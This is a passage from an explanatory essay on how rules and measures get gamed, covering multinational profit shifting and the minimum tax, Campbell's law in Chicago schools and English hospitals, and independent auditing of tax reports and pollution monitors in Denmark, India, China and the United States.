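A court can apply a purpose test only to its own country's law. Suppose a group makes a profit of $100 million a year selling software in a country that taxes profits at 30 percent. It transfers the copyright to a subsidiary on an island with no corporate tax, and the subsidiary charges it a licence fee of $90 million a year. The group then reports $10 million of profit at home and $90 million on the island. Its tax falls from $30 million to $3 million, although the same people still write and sell the software.

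This is *profit shifting*. Tax authorities try to limit it by requiring related companies to charge each other what unrelated companies would. An inspector can look up the price of a ton of copper, but nobody else sells this particular software, so the group's own experts estimate its price and the inspector has to show that the estimate is wrong. Banks had a similar advantage when they supplied the risk estimates for their own capital requirements.

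The economic substance doctrine helps less here than it did against the Ervins' options, because a licence attached to a real product will usually have some purpose besides tax. The drug company Perrigo assigned its rights in certain generic medicines to a foreign affiliate while an American affiliate kept distributing them. Davis Polk reports that a federal court in Michigan found for the company. The court said the business purpose test "is not a demanding standard", and that Perrigo met it because it intended to profit from selling the drugs.

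Courts also have no single purpose to apply. The country where customers live wants to tax the profit, and the island wants to attract it. A judge in the first country can disallow an inflated fee but can't make the island collect tax. Palan and Phillips (2022), in *Arbitrage power and the disappearing financialized firm*, add that a multinational is a network of separate companies, each subject to the law of the place that registered it, and that the network as a whole is not a legal person. In 2018, the 100 largest groups outside finance averaged more than 700 subsidiaries each, and a follow-up 18 months later found 7 percent more.

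Estimates of how much profit companies shift vary widely because researchers must infer it from incomplete accounts. The EU Tax Observatory, a research institute in Paris, estimated in its *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* that multinationals shifted about $1 trillion to tax havens in 2022. That was 35 percent of the profits they booked outside their home countries, and the shifting cost governments nearly a tenth of their corporate tax revenue. Some economists think such figures are too high because official data can count the same profit twice as it passes through a chain of subsidiaries.

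### A floor under the tax rate

The global minimum tax is meant to reduce the gain from shifting profits without deciding where the profits belong. It covers groups with annual revenue above 750 million euros. If a group pays less than 15 percent tax on its profits in some country, that country can charge a *top-up tax* for the difference. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can.

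The rules exempt some profit from the top-up where a group has employees and physical assets. This allowance began at 10 percent of payroll and 8 percent of tangible assets, and is due to fall to 5 percent of each by 2033. The following figures are for the software group, assuming the 5 percent allowance and no other source of tax on the island.

| Where the $100 million of profit is | Tax without a minimum | Tax with the 15 percent minimum |
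|---|---|---|
| All at home | $30 million | $30 million |
| $90 million on the island, with no staff or assets there | $3 million | $16.5 million |
| $90 million on the island, with $200 million of payroll and $500 million of assets there | $3 million | $11.25 million |

Under the minimum tax, a subsidiary with only a mailbox saves the group $13.5 million instead of $27 million. Moving real work to the island saves more, because the allowance removes $35 million from the top-up calculation. Companies therefore gain from moving jobs and factories as well as paper profits. The tax's designers accepted this because they wanted to let countries compete for real investment.

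Corporate groups and governments have already adjusted to the global minimum tax. Bloomberg Tax's *Corporates Can Find Ways to Maneuver Around Global Minimum Tax* (2026), an opinion article by the head of tax at a British trade union, describes groups that aim for a rate just above 15 percent and use a temporary safe harbor in the rules to replace the full computation with a simpler one. Some governments keep a nominal rate near 15 percent and return part of the money through subsidies or tax credits. The article gives no figures for how common these practices are. Even so, a group that pays 15 percent has much less to gain from shifting profits than one that pays nothing.

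The minimum tax needs enough large countries to enforce it. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement. House Republicans then passed a bill for a new tax aimed at some of the countries that applied the minimum to American companies. In June 2025 the G7 governments agreed in principle to exempt groups with American parents from the top-up taxes that other countries charge on profits earned outside their borders, and the wider group of countries adopted the exemption in January 2026. A country can still charge a top-up tax on profits that an American group books there, and the United States has a separate minimum tax on foreign income.

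A New York Times investigation, excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *Trump Clears Way for Corporate Tax Dodge Hidden in the Fine Print* (2026), examined the securities filings of nearly 500 companies. It found that the companies had avoided at least $40 billion in income taxes since the start of 2025 by attributing earnings to places such as Cyprus, Bermuda and the Cayman Islands. Many of the subsidiaries were in places where the companies had no employees, offices or customers. The newspaper attributes the savings to the withdrawal, but companies were shifting profits long before 2025, so they would probably have avoided some of the $40 billion anyway.

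### Gaps that legislatures choose to leave

Gregory's advisers, BDO Seidman and Liberty Global all found results that Congress hadn't intended. Governments negotiated the exemption for American groups, however, and knew what it would do. Only the unintended results are evidence about whether a written specification can hold, because a deliberate exemption doesn't show how well the rule was written.

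Courts already make this distinction. To subsidize exporters, Congress created a type of company that could receive payments and pass them on without doing any business. In *Summa Holdings* (2017), the owners of one such company sent the money to tax-free retirement accounts. The IRS objected that the payments had no substance, but the appeals court ruled for the taxpayers because Congress had deliberately authorized companies without substance. The law firm Miller & Chevalier observes that the economic substance doctrine also tends not to apply to tax credits meant to encourage investments that would otherwise make no economic sense.

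The drafters also chose to include the allowance for payroll and assets, so a company that builds a factory to use it is doing roughly what they expected. A company that briefly moved staff or equipment onto the island's books just to raise the allowance would be looking for a gap. By this test, much of the $40 billion is better evidence of what governments were willing to enforce than of whether a minimum tax would work if they all applied it.

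Legislatures sometimes choose to keep a gap that advisers found by searching. In 1997 Treasury tried to end arguments over classification by letting businesses choose, by ticking a box on a form, whether tax law would treat certain subsidiaries as separate companies. Advisers found that this choice could make US tax law ignore payments between a multinational's foreign subsidiaries, and multinationals soon used it to shift profits out of other countries without triggering American tax. Treasury tried to stop this in 1998 but retreated when companies and members of Congress objected. In 2006 the companies helped persuade Congress to pass a law that protected many of the same payments.

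## Does every rewarded measure become corrupted? Campbell's law in schools and hospitals

Companies avoid tax because their owners keep the money. Public schools and hospitals have no owners to enrich, and most of their staff want children to learn and patients to recover. Yet some of these institutions also meet their targets in ways that defeat the targets' purpose. The usual explanation is Campbell's law, though Donald Campbell made a weaker claim than the one people often attribute to him, that any measure becomes worthless once someone attaches a reward to it.

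### What Campbell and Goodhart wrote

Campbell, who studied how to evaluate social programs, stated the law in 1976. He wrote that an indicator becomes "more subject" to corruption the more people use it to make decisions (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). He offered this as a pessimistic generalization about the United States and admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

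In one anecdote, people trusted Chicago's census figures more than its vote counts, although elaborate safeguards protected the vote counts and hardly any protected the census. Campbell thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while politicians had made little use of the census. In another, police were under pressure to raise their *clearance rate*, the share of crimes they solve, and some burglars got lighter sentences by confessing to extra break-ins, including some they probably hadn't committed. In Texarkana, private contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the pupils answers to questions on the test.

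All of this supports the view that corruption is a matter of degree, and that a measure can become more corrupted with use and still be worth having. Campbell thought achievement tests could be good indicators of learning as long as teachers didn't teach to the test. He also named an apparent exception, the US cost-of-living index, which seemed fairly resistant to distortion although it affected political decisions, and he wanted researchers to find out why. An outside evaluator had exposed the Texarkana contractors, and Campbell hoped governments could make outside evaluation routine.

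Charles Goodhart had made his remark a year earlier, about British monetary policy. He wrote that a pattern in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when officials try to use it for control. If a central bank relies on a past relationship between interest rates and the money supply, for example, banks and borrowers may respond in ways that end the relationship, even if nobody falsifies anything. Campbell was more worried about people tampering with the figures and about damage to the work itself. The popular version, that a measure "ceases to be a good measure" when it becomes a target, is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording from 1997, which leaves out the hedges both men used.

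### Four ways a measure and a goal separate

Manheim and Garrabrant, writing partly about AI safety, sort these failures by cause. The examples here apply their categories to schools and hospitals.

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking the highest scores also picks the luckiest | A surgeon with no deaths this year may be lucky as well as good |
| Extremal | The measure follows the goal in the usual range but not beyond it | Short stays suggest an efficient hospital, until it sends people home too early |
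| Causal | Someone raises the measure by a route that bypasses the goal | A teacher coaches pupils in test-taking, so their scores become a worse guide to what they know |
| Adversarial | Someone with a different goal exploits the measure | A contractor teaches the answers |

Manheim and Garrabrant put Campbell's law in the adversarial category. The regressional problem affects every imperfect measure but is comparatively mild. If a surgeon operates on 100 people a year and 2 die on average, one extra death raises that year's rate by half. A hospital that hires the surgeon with the lowest rate will probably see a somewhat higher rate afterward. It will still get a better surgeon, on average, than by picking at random, and using several years of data would narrow the gap.

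Goodhart effects can also make outcomes worse, not just limit improvement. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the true goal plus an error, and shows that the effect of selecting for high scores depends on how often very large errors occur. If the errors follow a normal distribution, selecting higher scores keeps improving quality, but by less than the scores suggest. If extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme quality, higher scores among the top scorers go with lower quality.

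Suppose classes' real gains average 15 points a year, with a standard deviation of 5, and in one class in 100 someone alters the answer sheets to add another 30 points. A school district that wants to reward good teaching has to choose a cutoff.

| The district rewards classes that gain more than | Average real gain of the winners | Share of winners who cheated |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 22 | 6 percent |
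| 25 points | 23 | 31 percent |
| 30 points | 17 | 88 percent |

Without cheating, the highest cutoff would select classes with an average gain of about 31, but with cheating it selects mostly ordinary classes. The district therefore does better with a lower cutoff. It could also investigate the largest gains before paying for them.

### Teachers who changed the answers

In 1996 Chicago's school district began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15 percent of their pupils reached national norms in reading on its annual test. It soon also required pupils in some grades to reach a minimum score before they could move up.

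Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for teachers and administrators who had altered pupils' answers. Using every answer from pupils in grades three to seven between 1993 and 2000, they searched for classes that showed two signs together. The first was a jump in scores followed by a small gain or a fall the next year, since altering answers raises scores without teaching pupils anything. The second was an unusual pattern of answers, such as identical runs across many pupils, or pupils who missed easy questions and got hard ones right.

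Honest classes sometimes show strange answers, or scores that jump and then fall, by chance. Suppose 5 percent of 1,000 classes show the first sign by chance and 5 percent show the second. If the signs are unrelated, two or three classes will show both. If 13 classes show both, chance doesn't explain about ten of them. In the Chicago data, the signs were almost unrelated across most classes, but the jump-and-fall pattern was far more common among those with the strangest answers. From this excess, Jacob and Levitt estimated that someone cheated on at least one test in 4 to 5 percent of classes each year.

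The true figure for cheating is probably higher. When the researchers tested their method by altering answers themselves, it caught fewer than 4 percent of cases where they had changed three answers for a quarter of the class. It found no cheating when they shuffled pupils into imaginary classes, so the method itself wasn't producing the pattern.

Cheating rose with the stakes, as Campbell's law implies. Overall, it occurred in about 1.1 percent of classes on any one test. In classes one standard deviation below average, the probation policy raised the rate by about 0.4 percentage points and the promotion rule by about 0.65. The rate did not change significantly in stronger classes, which faced little risk from either policy. But the researchers calculated that even if the extra cheating raised each affected class by two grade levels, the citywide reading average would rise by only about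 a hundredth of a grade level.

In 2002 Arne Duncan, the head of Chicago's schools, invited Jacob and Levitt to try their method for detecting cheating by teachers on new test results. A few weeks after the first test, 117 classes took another version of it (Jacob and Levitt 2002, *Catching Cheating Teachers*). Staff from the district's accountability office ran the retest and guarded the answer sheets. A typical pupil gains about 15 points on the test in a year.

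| Why the district retested the class | Average change in reading score |
|---|---|
| Strange answers and a large gain | −16.2 |
| Strange answers without a large gain | −8.8 |
| Anonymous accusation | −6.8 |
| Large gain with normal answers | Slight rise |
| Chosen at random | −2.3 (reading and math combined) |

The most suspicious classes lost more than a year's worth of progress in a few weeks. The retest didn't count toward anything, so pupils might have tried less hard, but the last two groups suggest that this made little difference. Those groups are also evidence that rewarding a measure doesn't always corrupt it, because some teachers had produced large gains on a high-stakes test honestly, and their pupils kept those gains. The district opened investigations into 29 classes. The researchers knew of only one case in the previous decade in which cheating on this test had led to disciplinary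 action.

### Gains that don't carry over to another test

Most ways of teaching to a test are legal. A teacher can spend the year on the kinds of questions that usually appear and neglect the rest, as the multitask model predicts. Researchers can't detect this from answer sheets, so they compare scores on the rewarded test with scores on one that has no stakes for schools.

Jacob and Levitt report that much of the improvement on high-stakes tests did not extend to other tests of seemingly the same skills. One study they cite, published in 2000 by Stephen Klein and colleagues at the research organization RAND, found that Texas pupils gained several times as much on the state's test as on the national one. Part of such a difference can be legitimate, because a state may test what it most wants taught, and a national test may cover other things. But a parent who used the Texas scores to judge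 how much children had learned would have been badly misled.

In 2011, Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob used the same low-stakes national test to study whether accountability had improved learning. The federal No Child Left Behind Act, signed in 2002, made every state test its pupils and penalize schools that did badly. Some states already had such systems, so Dee and Jacob compared their later progress with that of states that had to start one. By 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade math scores by about 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 59th percentile. Fourth-grade reading didn't improve. Schools gained nothing from a high score on the national test, so the math improvement was probably real learning. Scores on a rewarded test can still exaggerate real progress.

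### Targets and terror in English hospitals

From 2001 the British government published star ratings for hospital and ambulance trusts in England. It based each rating on about 50 measures but gave most weight to a few key targets, many of them limits on waiting times. Managers whose trusts did badly faced public embarrassment and could lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call the system "targets and terror" and compare it to Soviet production planning.

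Reported performance improved quickly. From 1996, ambulance services were supposed to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, yet in 1999–2000 some reached only 40 percent. When this became a key target for the ratings in 2002–03, even the worst service reached nearly 70 percent by the end of the year. In emergency departments, the share of patients who stayed more than four hours fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent in spring 2004.

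Some of the ambulance improvement was false. Inspectors found evidence that a third of the services had "corrected" response times. Typical altered records showed many calls taking just under eight minutes and suspiciously few taking slightly longer. Changing the times of slightly late calls can improve the figures only so far. For example, a service that reaches 60 percent of its emergencies in time and another 8 percent within the following minute can raise its figure only to 68 percent this way. Services had much more room to improve their figures, without reaching anyone sooner, by choosing which calls to class as life-threatening. The share they classed this way ranged from under 10 percent to over 50 percent.

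Some hospitals also brought in extra staff or canceled operations while the government was measuring emergency waits. Some left patients in ambulances outside until they were sure of seeing them within four hours. Where a target limited how long a patient could wait on a trolley for a bed, hospitals put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. In the most harmful case that Bevan and Hood describe, a large hospital met its target for new eye appointments without falsifying figures, by canceling and delaying follow-ups, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients lost their sight over two years, and this was probably an undercount.

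Patient surveys give a rough independent check on the emergency figures. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96 percent of patients had spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77 percent of patients surveyed said they had, so the official figure was apparently far too high. In the survey two years earlier the share was only 69 percent, which suggests that waits did get shorter. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but that would affect both surveys.

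Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody could tell how much of the reported improvement was real, because nobody had systematically audited the data. In the studies they reviewed, the share of organizations that gamed a target ranged from 7 to 33 percent. They also worried that gaming would spread as honest managers learned that honesty put them at a disadvantage.

### Researchers who looked for the damage

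Economists could separate the effect of England's targets from other changes by comparing England with Scotland, which had the same kind of health service and controlled its own health policy from 1999. Both countries limited waits for planned surgery, but only England combined a falling limit with published hospital results and the threat of dismissal. England's limit fell from 18 months in 2001 to six months at the end of 2005. Scotland already had a 12-month limit, which it enforced weakly and lowered to nine months in 2003–04.

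Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, compared how waits changed in the two countries and checked the results against differences among English hospitals. The targets cut the average wait by 13 days, and by much more for those who had waited longest. The researchers also looked for the side effects critics expected. English hospitals treated more planned patients without treating fewer emergencies, and there was no sign that they had put patients close to the limit ahead of sicker ones. The quality of care didn't fall, and by some measures it improved.

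Propper and colleagues found some manipulation but no resulting harm to patients' health. English hospitals could take patients who were not ready for surgery out of the count by suspending them or removing them from the list, and they used both methods to help meet the target.

The main result is fairly robust. Propper (2008) found that long waits in England fell relative to Scotland in both published and unpublished waiting data, though the size of the effect differed between the two. According to OHE (2016), a London health economics institute, the share of English patients who waited more than six months fell by about 6 or 7 percentage points.

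A shorter time on the official waiting list doesn't always mean a shorter total wait, though. Healthcare Economist's *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (2014) quotes a study of joint replacements between 2006 and 2009. Official waits fell sharply, but the total time patients spent in hospital care before the operation did not. Patients with short official waits had spent longer being assessed before a hospital put them on the list. England's next main target, 18 weeks, closed this gap by counting from the family doctor's referral.

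Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, studied the four-hour target for emergency departments, using data from all 155 English hospital trusts. They looked for *effort substitution*, in which staff neglect whatever nobody measures, and gaming, in which staff make performance on the target look better than it is. Waiting times fell dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and the researchers found no evidence of any of the harmful effects that critics had predicted.

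This seems to contradict Bevan and Hood, but they used different evidence. They relied heavily on inquiries and reports about particular hospitals, which can show that a practice exists without showing that it is common enough to affect the national results. A statistical study can establish that average care didn't get worse, but it may miss a queue of ambulances outside one hospital, or any practice that leaves no trace in the data. Together, the evidence suggests that English hospitals gamed their waiting targets fairly often, but that patients were still better off on average because of the targets.

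### Stakes, records and the cost of cheating

Governments can avoid corrupting a measure by attaching no reward or penalty to it, but then performance may not improve. The eight-minute ambulance target had little apparent effect on the weaker services until it became part of the star ratings. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) notes that the whole UK had the same target but only England included it in a public ranking. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) describes hospital policies in Wales and England as similar before 2001. Afterwards, the main difference was what happened to hospitals that failed. By 2002, according to the LSE, where Bevan worked, waits had fallen in England and risen in Wales.

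High stakes therefore encourage both honest effort and cheating, and the size of the stakes doesn't predict which will dominate. Some Chicago teachers cheated even though they faced fairly mild threats. The district had not replaced the staff of any elementary school under the probation policy.

It matters more who records the result. In Chicago, teachers who supervised their own pupils' test were roughly 50 percent more likely to cheat than those who supervised someone else's. English hospitals also recorded their own waiting times, but a patient who has waited a year for a new hip knows it and can complain to a newspaper. A child whose answers somebody changed after school probably never finds out.

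Managers also compare the cost of cheating with the cost of doing better. Suppose a hospital can bring one more patient under the limit by spending £500 on an evening operation, or by altering the record for free. If the manager values the job at £50,000 and has a 2 percent chance of losing it, altering the record has an expected cost of £1,000, so the operation is cheaper. If the chance is 0.5 percent, the expected cost falls to £250, and a manager who cares only about the money will alter the record.

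The ambulance data may have looked worse than the data on long hospital waits because changing a response time by 30 seconds is easier than hiding a wait of several months. English hospitals also had rapidly growing budgets in these years, so they could afford to treat more people, whereas Chicago's weakest teachers had no comparably easy way to raise scores honestly. Cheating took more effort in classes that combined two grades, because a teacher needed two sets of answers, and it was about 65 percent less likely there.

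Rule-makers can revise a target to block a known way of gaming it. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* describes a later review in England that shortened the limit for the most urgent calls to seven minutes but stopped the clock only when the right kind of vehicle arrived. A service could no longer meet the target by sending whichever vehicle could get there first.

### What would count as a fair test

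The famous examples of Campbell's law, like histories of loopholes, come mostly from failures. To test the law fairly, researchers would choose measures before anyone knew how they turned out, including dull ones like the cost-of-living index. They would raise the stakes in some places and not in others, preferably at random. They would also need a second, unrewarded measure of the same purpose. Outsiders would collect it from before the change until years afterwards, since people take time to find ways around a target.

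Such a test would show both whether the rewarded measure had been corrupted and whether the target had done good or harm. If the rewarded score rose by 10 points after the stakes went up and the independent score rose by 6, the wider gap would support Campbell's law, but the target would still have done some good. If the independent score fell, the target would have done harm. If both scores rose by 10 wherever the stakes went up, the measure would be an exception to the law, and if most measures behaved that way, the law would be false. Researchers would also have to list in advance which neglected activities to check, such as follow-up eye appointments, because a second measure of waiting times would not have detected the 25 people who lost their sight.

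No existing study meets all of these conditions. Propper and colleagues used a comparison country and checked many outcomes outside the target, but they relied largely on hospitals' own records. Dee and Jacob used an independent test, but it covered only some of what schools teach. The Chicago retest directly measured the gap between the rewarded score and an uncorrupted one, but only for 117 classes in one year. A district could cheaply repeat it every year in a random sample of classes and see whether the gap grows as the stakes rise.

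## What happens when someone else does the measuring? Audits, tax reports and pollution monitors

Chicago's school district ran its retest only once, but tax agencies get outside measurements of most people's income every year, because employers report the wages they pay and banks report interest. If an employee leaves $5,000 of wages off a tax return, the return won't match what the employer reported to the agency.

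### Income that someone else reports

In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) measured how reports from third parties, such as employers and banks, affect tax evasion in Denmark. The tax authority drew a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers and thoroughly audited a random half of them. People had hidden about 0.3 percent of the income that third parties reported and roughly 40 percent of the income that only they reported. Third parties report about 95 percent of Danish income. Out of every 100 kroner, people therefore hid about 0.3 of those 95 and 2 of the remaining 5. Denmark's low overall evasion rate seems to come more from third-party reporting than from unusual honesty.

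The next year the authority sent randomly chosen taxpayers letters threatening an audit. The letters raised self-reported income but had no effect on income that a third party also reported, where people had almost nothing left to correct. In Becker's formula, an employer's report already brings the chance of detection close to one, so a letter can't raise it much further.

The pattern is similar in the United States, where people report wages with 99 percent accuracy but misreport about 55 percent of income with little or no outside reporting, such as some business, farm and rental income, according to Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. The latest estimate of the *tax gap*, the tax that people owe but don't pay voluntarily and on time, is $696 billion for 2022. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax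 Gap for 2022* attributes $381 billion of this to individuals who understated their income tax. Income with little or no outside reporting accounts for 47 percent of that $381 billion.

The American figures are weaker evidence than the Danish ones. The IRS projected them from audits of 2014–2016 returns, so they are little evidence of how taxpayers behaved in 2022. Wages also differ from business income because employers usually withhold tax from them, and the IRS finds that withholding improves compliance further. The Danish rates, however, include only the evasion that auditors found. Auditors easily miss cash, so the true rate for self-reported income is probably higher.

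Employers could help their workers evade tax, but a large employer has good reasons not to. It deducts wages from its taxable profit, and any of its employees could expose the scheme. By contrast, a plumber and a customer both gain if they agree on a cash price, and no one else has to know about it.

An outside report also protects only the number it covers. Paul Carrillo, Dina Pomeranz and Monica Singhal showed this in a 2017 study of companies in Ecuador. The tax authority wrote to companies that had declared less revenue than other sources showed. Those that amended their returns raised their declared revenue, often to exactly the figure in the letter, but also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue. A company that had declared revenue of $100,000 and costs of $90,000 might amend them to $150,000 and $138,000. Its taxable profit would rise by only $2,000,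 from $10,000 to $12,000, although the authority had found $50,000 of missing revenue.

### Auditors whom the polluter hires

Employers keep records of the wages they pay, but no other party records how much smoke a firm emits, so regulators have to send someone to measure it. They often let the polluter hire that person.

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required yearly audits of its highly polluting plants since 1996. A certified private firm visits each plant three times a year, samples its air and water pollution, and reports to the regulator. Under the original system, the plant chose and paid the firm. A firm could lose its certificate for a false report and couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, while the proper tests for a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many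 auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took all 473 eligible plants in two regions and randomly put about half of them under new arrangements for 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
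2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the audit found.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, whose auditors weren't expecting it. Those auditors had reported 7 percent of the plants over the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the colleges found 59 percent over it. Most of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it.

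| Plants | Auditors' particulate readings just under the limit | Colleges' readings just under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73 percent | 19 percent |
| New system | 39 percent | 14 percent |

The colleges' readings did not bunch under the limit, as they would have if the innocent explanation were true and plants were saving money by cleaning their smoke just enough to comply.

Across all pollutants, the new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported more pollution at the plants that had not hired them, so the reform changed how auditors behaved and didn't just attract more honest ones. Auditors were still not fully honest under the new system, since 39 percent of their particulate readings fell just under the limit.

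About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, from 57 to about 60 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The size of the reduction also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14, although they had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

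The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show which ones mattered. Auditors reported sharply more pollution when their pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped. The changes probably also depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Without repeat readings, an auditor could take the higher fee and invent the numbers as before. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have started to collude with the auditors they were checking.

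### Automatic monitors in Chinese cities

China's central government had to check on its own local officials. City leaders' careers have depended partly on environmental targets since 2005, and cities used to run their own air monitors. From 2013, the central government built a network of automatic monitoring stations.

In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared reported pollution just before and after the day each city's monitoring became automatic. Weather and factory emissions were unlikely to change abruptly on that day, so a sudden jump in the figures would mean that the earlier ones had been too low. Across 654 such comparisons, reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, immediately rose by 35 percent and stayed higher. The researchers found the most underreporting in poor and heavily polluted cities, a pattern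 with no obvious explanation if the new instruments simply read higher than the old ones. Online searches for face masks and air filters also increased after the switch, so the false figures had probably led people to protect themselves too little.

Officials who could no longer alter pollution readings directly could still tamper with the air around the sensor. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) reports that they commonly sprayed water near a station to lower its particulate readings. Officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, and sometimes removed it when the readings became suspiciously low.

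In 2016 the central government took the monitoring stations away from the cities, and chose and paid six private companies to run them. It assigned each company cities scattered across several provinces to make local ties harder to form. But a city could still buy other things from the company that ran its monitors. The share of cities that had given that company a contract was 12.5 percent before the reform and rose by 16.6 percentage points afterwards. The increase came from cities whose leaders were young enough for another promotion, while leaders too close to retirement gave the companies no extra business.

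After a city signed such a contract, its stations reported cleaner air, but satellites detected no change. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that the collusion undid 65 to 130 percent of what the reform had achieved in these cities. Officials also took less action over air pollution against firms within 15 kilometers of a station than against firms farther away. Their enforcement of noise and water rules did not change in this way.

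Satellite readings are much less precise than those from ground stations, so they might miss a small real improvement. Cities also chose when to sign contracts, and a company hoping for one might underreport pollution beforehand, which would make the measured effect too small. Still, the drop in enforcement is hard to explain if official pressure on polluters was really making the air cleaner. The study also suggests that a regulator judging a monitor's independence has to look at everything the measured party could pay the monitor for, including work unrelated to monitoring.

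### Air that is cleaner one day in six

Polluters can evade an air monitor without corrupting it if they know when it is off. Under the US Clean Air Act, state and local agencies run many air monitors intermittently. These sites typically operate once every 3, 6 or 12 days, according to the law firm Mitchell Williams's summary of an inspector general's report. The dates are predictable, so anyone can find out when a monitor will be running.

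*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to compare the air over monitored areas on the sampling days of the six-day schedule with the air on the days between. The air was significantly worse on unmonitored days. Weekends can't explain the difference, because a six-day cycle moves through every day of the week. The average difference was under 2 percent, but it was larger in periods of high pollution, when an area was most at risk of breaking the federal standard. According to the American Economic Association's summary, the counties with the biggest gaps tended to have wood-products factories and mines.

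Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions. They have a reason to do so because an area that breaks the standard faces stricter federal requirements. Most of this is avoidance rather than evasion, since it is lawful both to issue a warning and to schedule a factory's dirtiest work for an unmonitored day.

An agency could remove the advantage at little cost by choosing the monitoring days at random and keeping them secret. A factory that wants to be clean whenever the monitor runs now has to be clean on only 61 known days a year, but would have to be clean on all 365 if it didn't know which days those were. The same principle applies to on-road vehicle tests. But local agencies run the pollution monitors, so the days would have to be kept secret from them too.

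Some local agencies may also switch monitors off at convenient times. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, by Mu, Rubin and Zou, examines a Jersey City monitor that officials were suspected of shutting down during a large traffic jam in 2013. The monitor collected 33 percent fewer samples on days when the local government had issued a pollution alert. The researchers then tested more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters with similar behavior in 14 metropolitan areas. Bad conditions can cause equipment to fail, but failures that coincide with the government's own pollution forecasts still need to be explained.

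### Meters inside the smokestack

Monitors near the ground also miss pollution that passes above them. The Clean Air Act of 1970 regulated sulfur dioxide mainly by its concentration in the local air, and many power companies responded by building taller smokestacks. The United States had two stacks over 500 feet in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985. The gas traveled over the local monitors and came down in other states as acid rain.

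In 1990 Congress changed what the government measured. It limited the total tons of sulfur dioxide that power plants could emit and required each plant to hold a tradable permit, called an allowance, for every ton it emitted. A taller stack no longer helped a plant comply, because plants had to measure the gas inside the stack. The program began in 1995 with the 110 dirtiest plants and expanded in 2000 to most of the rest.

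The instruments take a reading at least every 15 minutes, and plants send hourly figures to the EPA. Plants have to calibrate the equipment daily and have testers compare it with reference instruments once or twice a year. If readings are missing, the plant must fill the gap with a substitute figure, which is higher the more often the monitor has been down. At worst, the plant has to assume it was emitting as much as it could. Switching off a monitor on a dirty day therefore costs a power plant money, whereas in a city it keeps a bad reading out of the record.

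Power plants' sulfur dioxide emissions fell from 15.7 million tons in 1990 to about 5 million in 2010 and under 1 million by 2020. Nearly every plant has held enough allowances each year. A plant that falls short owes a statutory penalty of $2,000 a ton, adjusted for inflation, and must make up the missing allowances. Much of the decline had other causes, such as cheap low-sulfur coal, later regulations and the shift to natural gas, so it doesn't show how much the monitors contributed. Satellites provide a better check on the monitors. In 2011 Vitali Fioletov and colleagues found that sulfur dioxide around the largest American coal plants had dropped by about 40 percent within a few years, close to the reduction the plants reported.

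The plants own and pay for these monitors, so the measurement is not fully independent. The arrangement seems to work because the plants have so little discretion. The same technology has done less well in China, which tightened its limits for coal plants in 2014. Valerie Karplus, Shuang Zhang and Douglas Almond found that the plants' continuous monitors then showed a drop of about 14 percent in sulfur dioxide. In the regions with the strictest limits, where plants reported the largest reductions, satellite data did not show a matching improvement.

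### Purposes that no instrument can read

All of these studies concern quantities that somebody else could have measured at the time. An engineering college can repeat a particulate reading ten days later and get something close to the first answer if the first was honest. Nobody can check a bank's forecast of loan defaults this way, or the price one subsidiary charges another for unique software. An independent expert can only offer another opinion. Tax shelters raise a similar problem, because the authorities may know about every payment and still disagree with the taxpayer about how to classify them.

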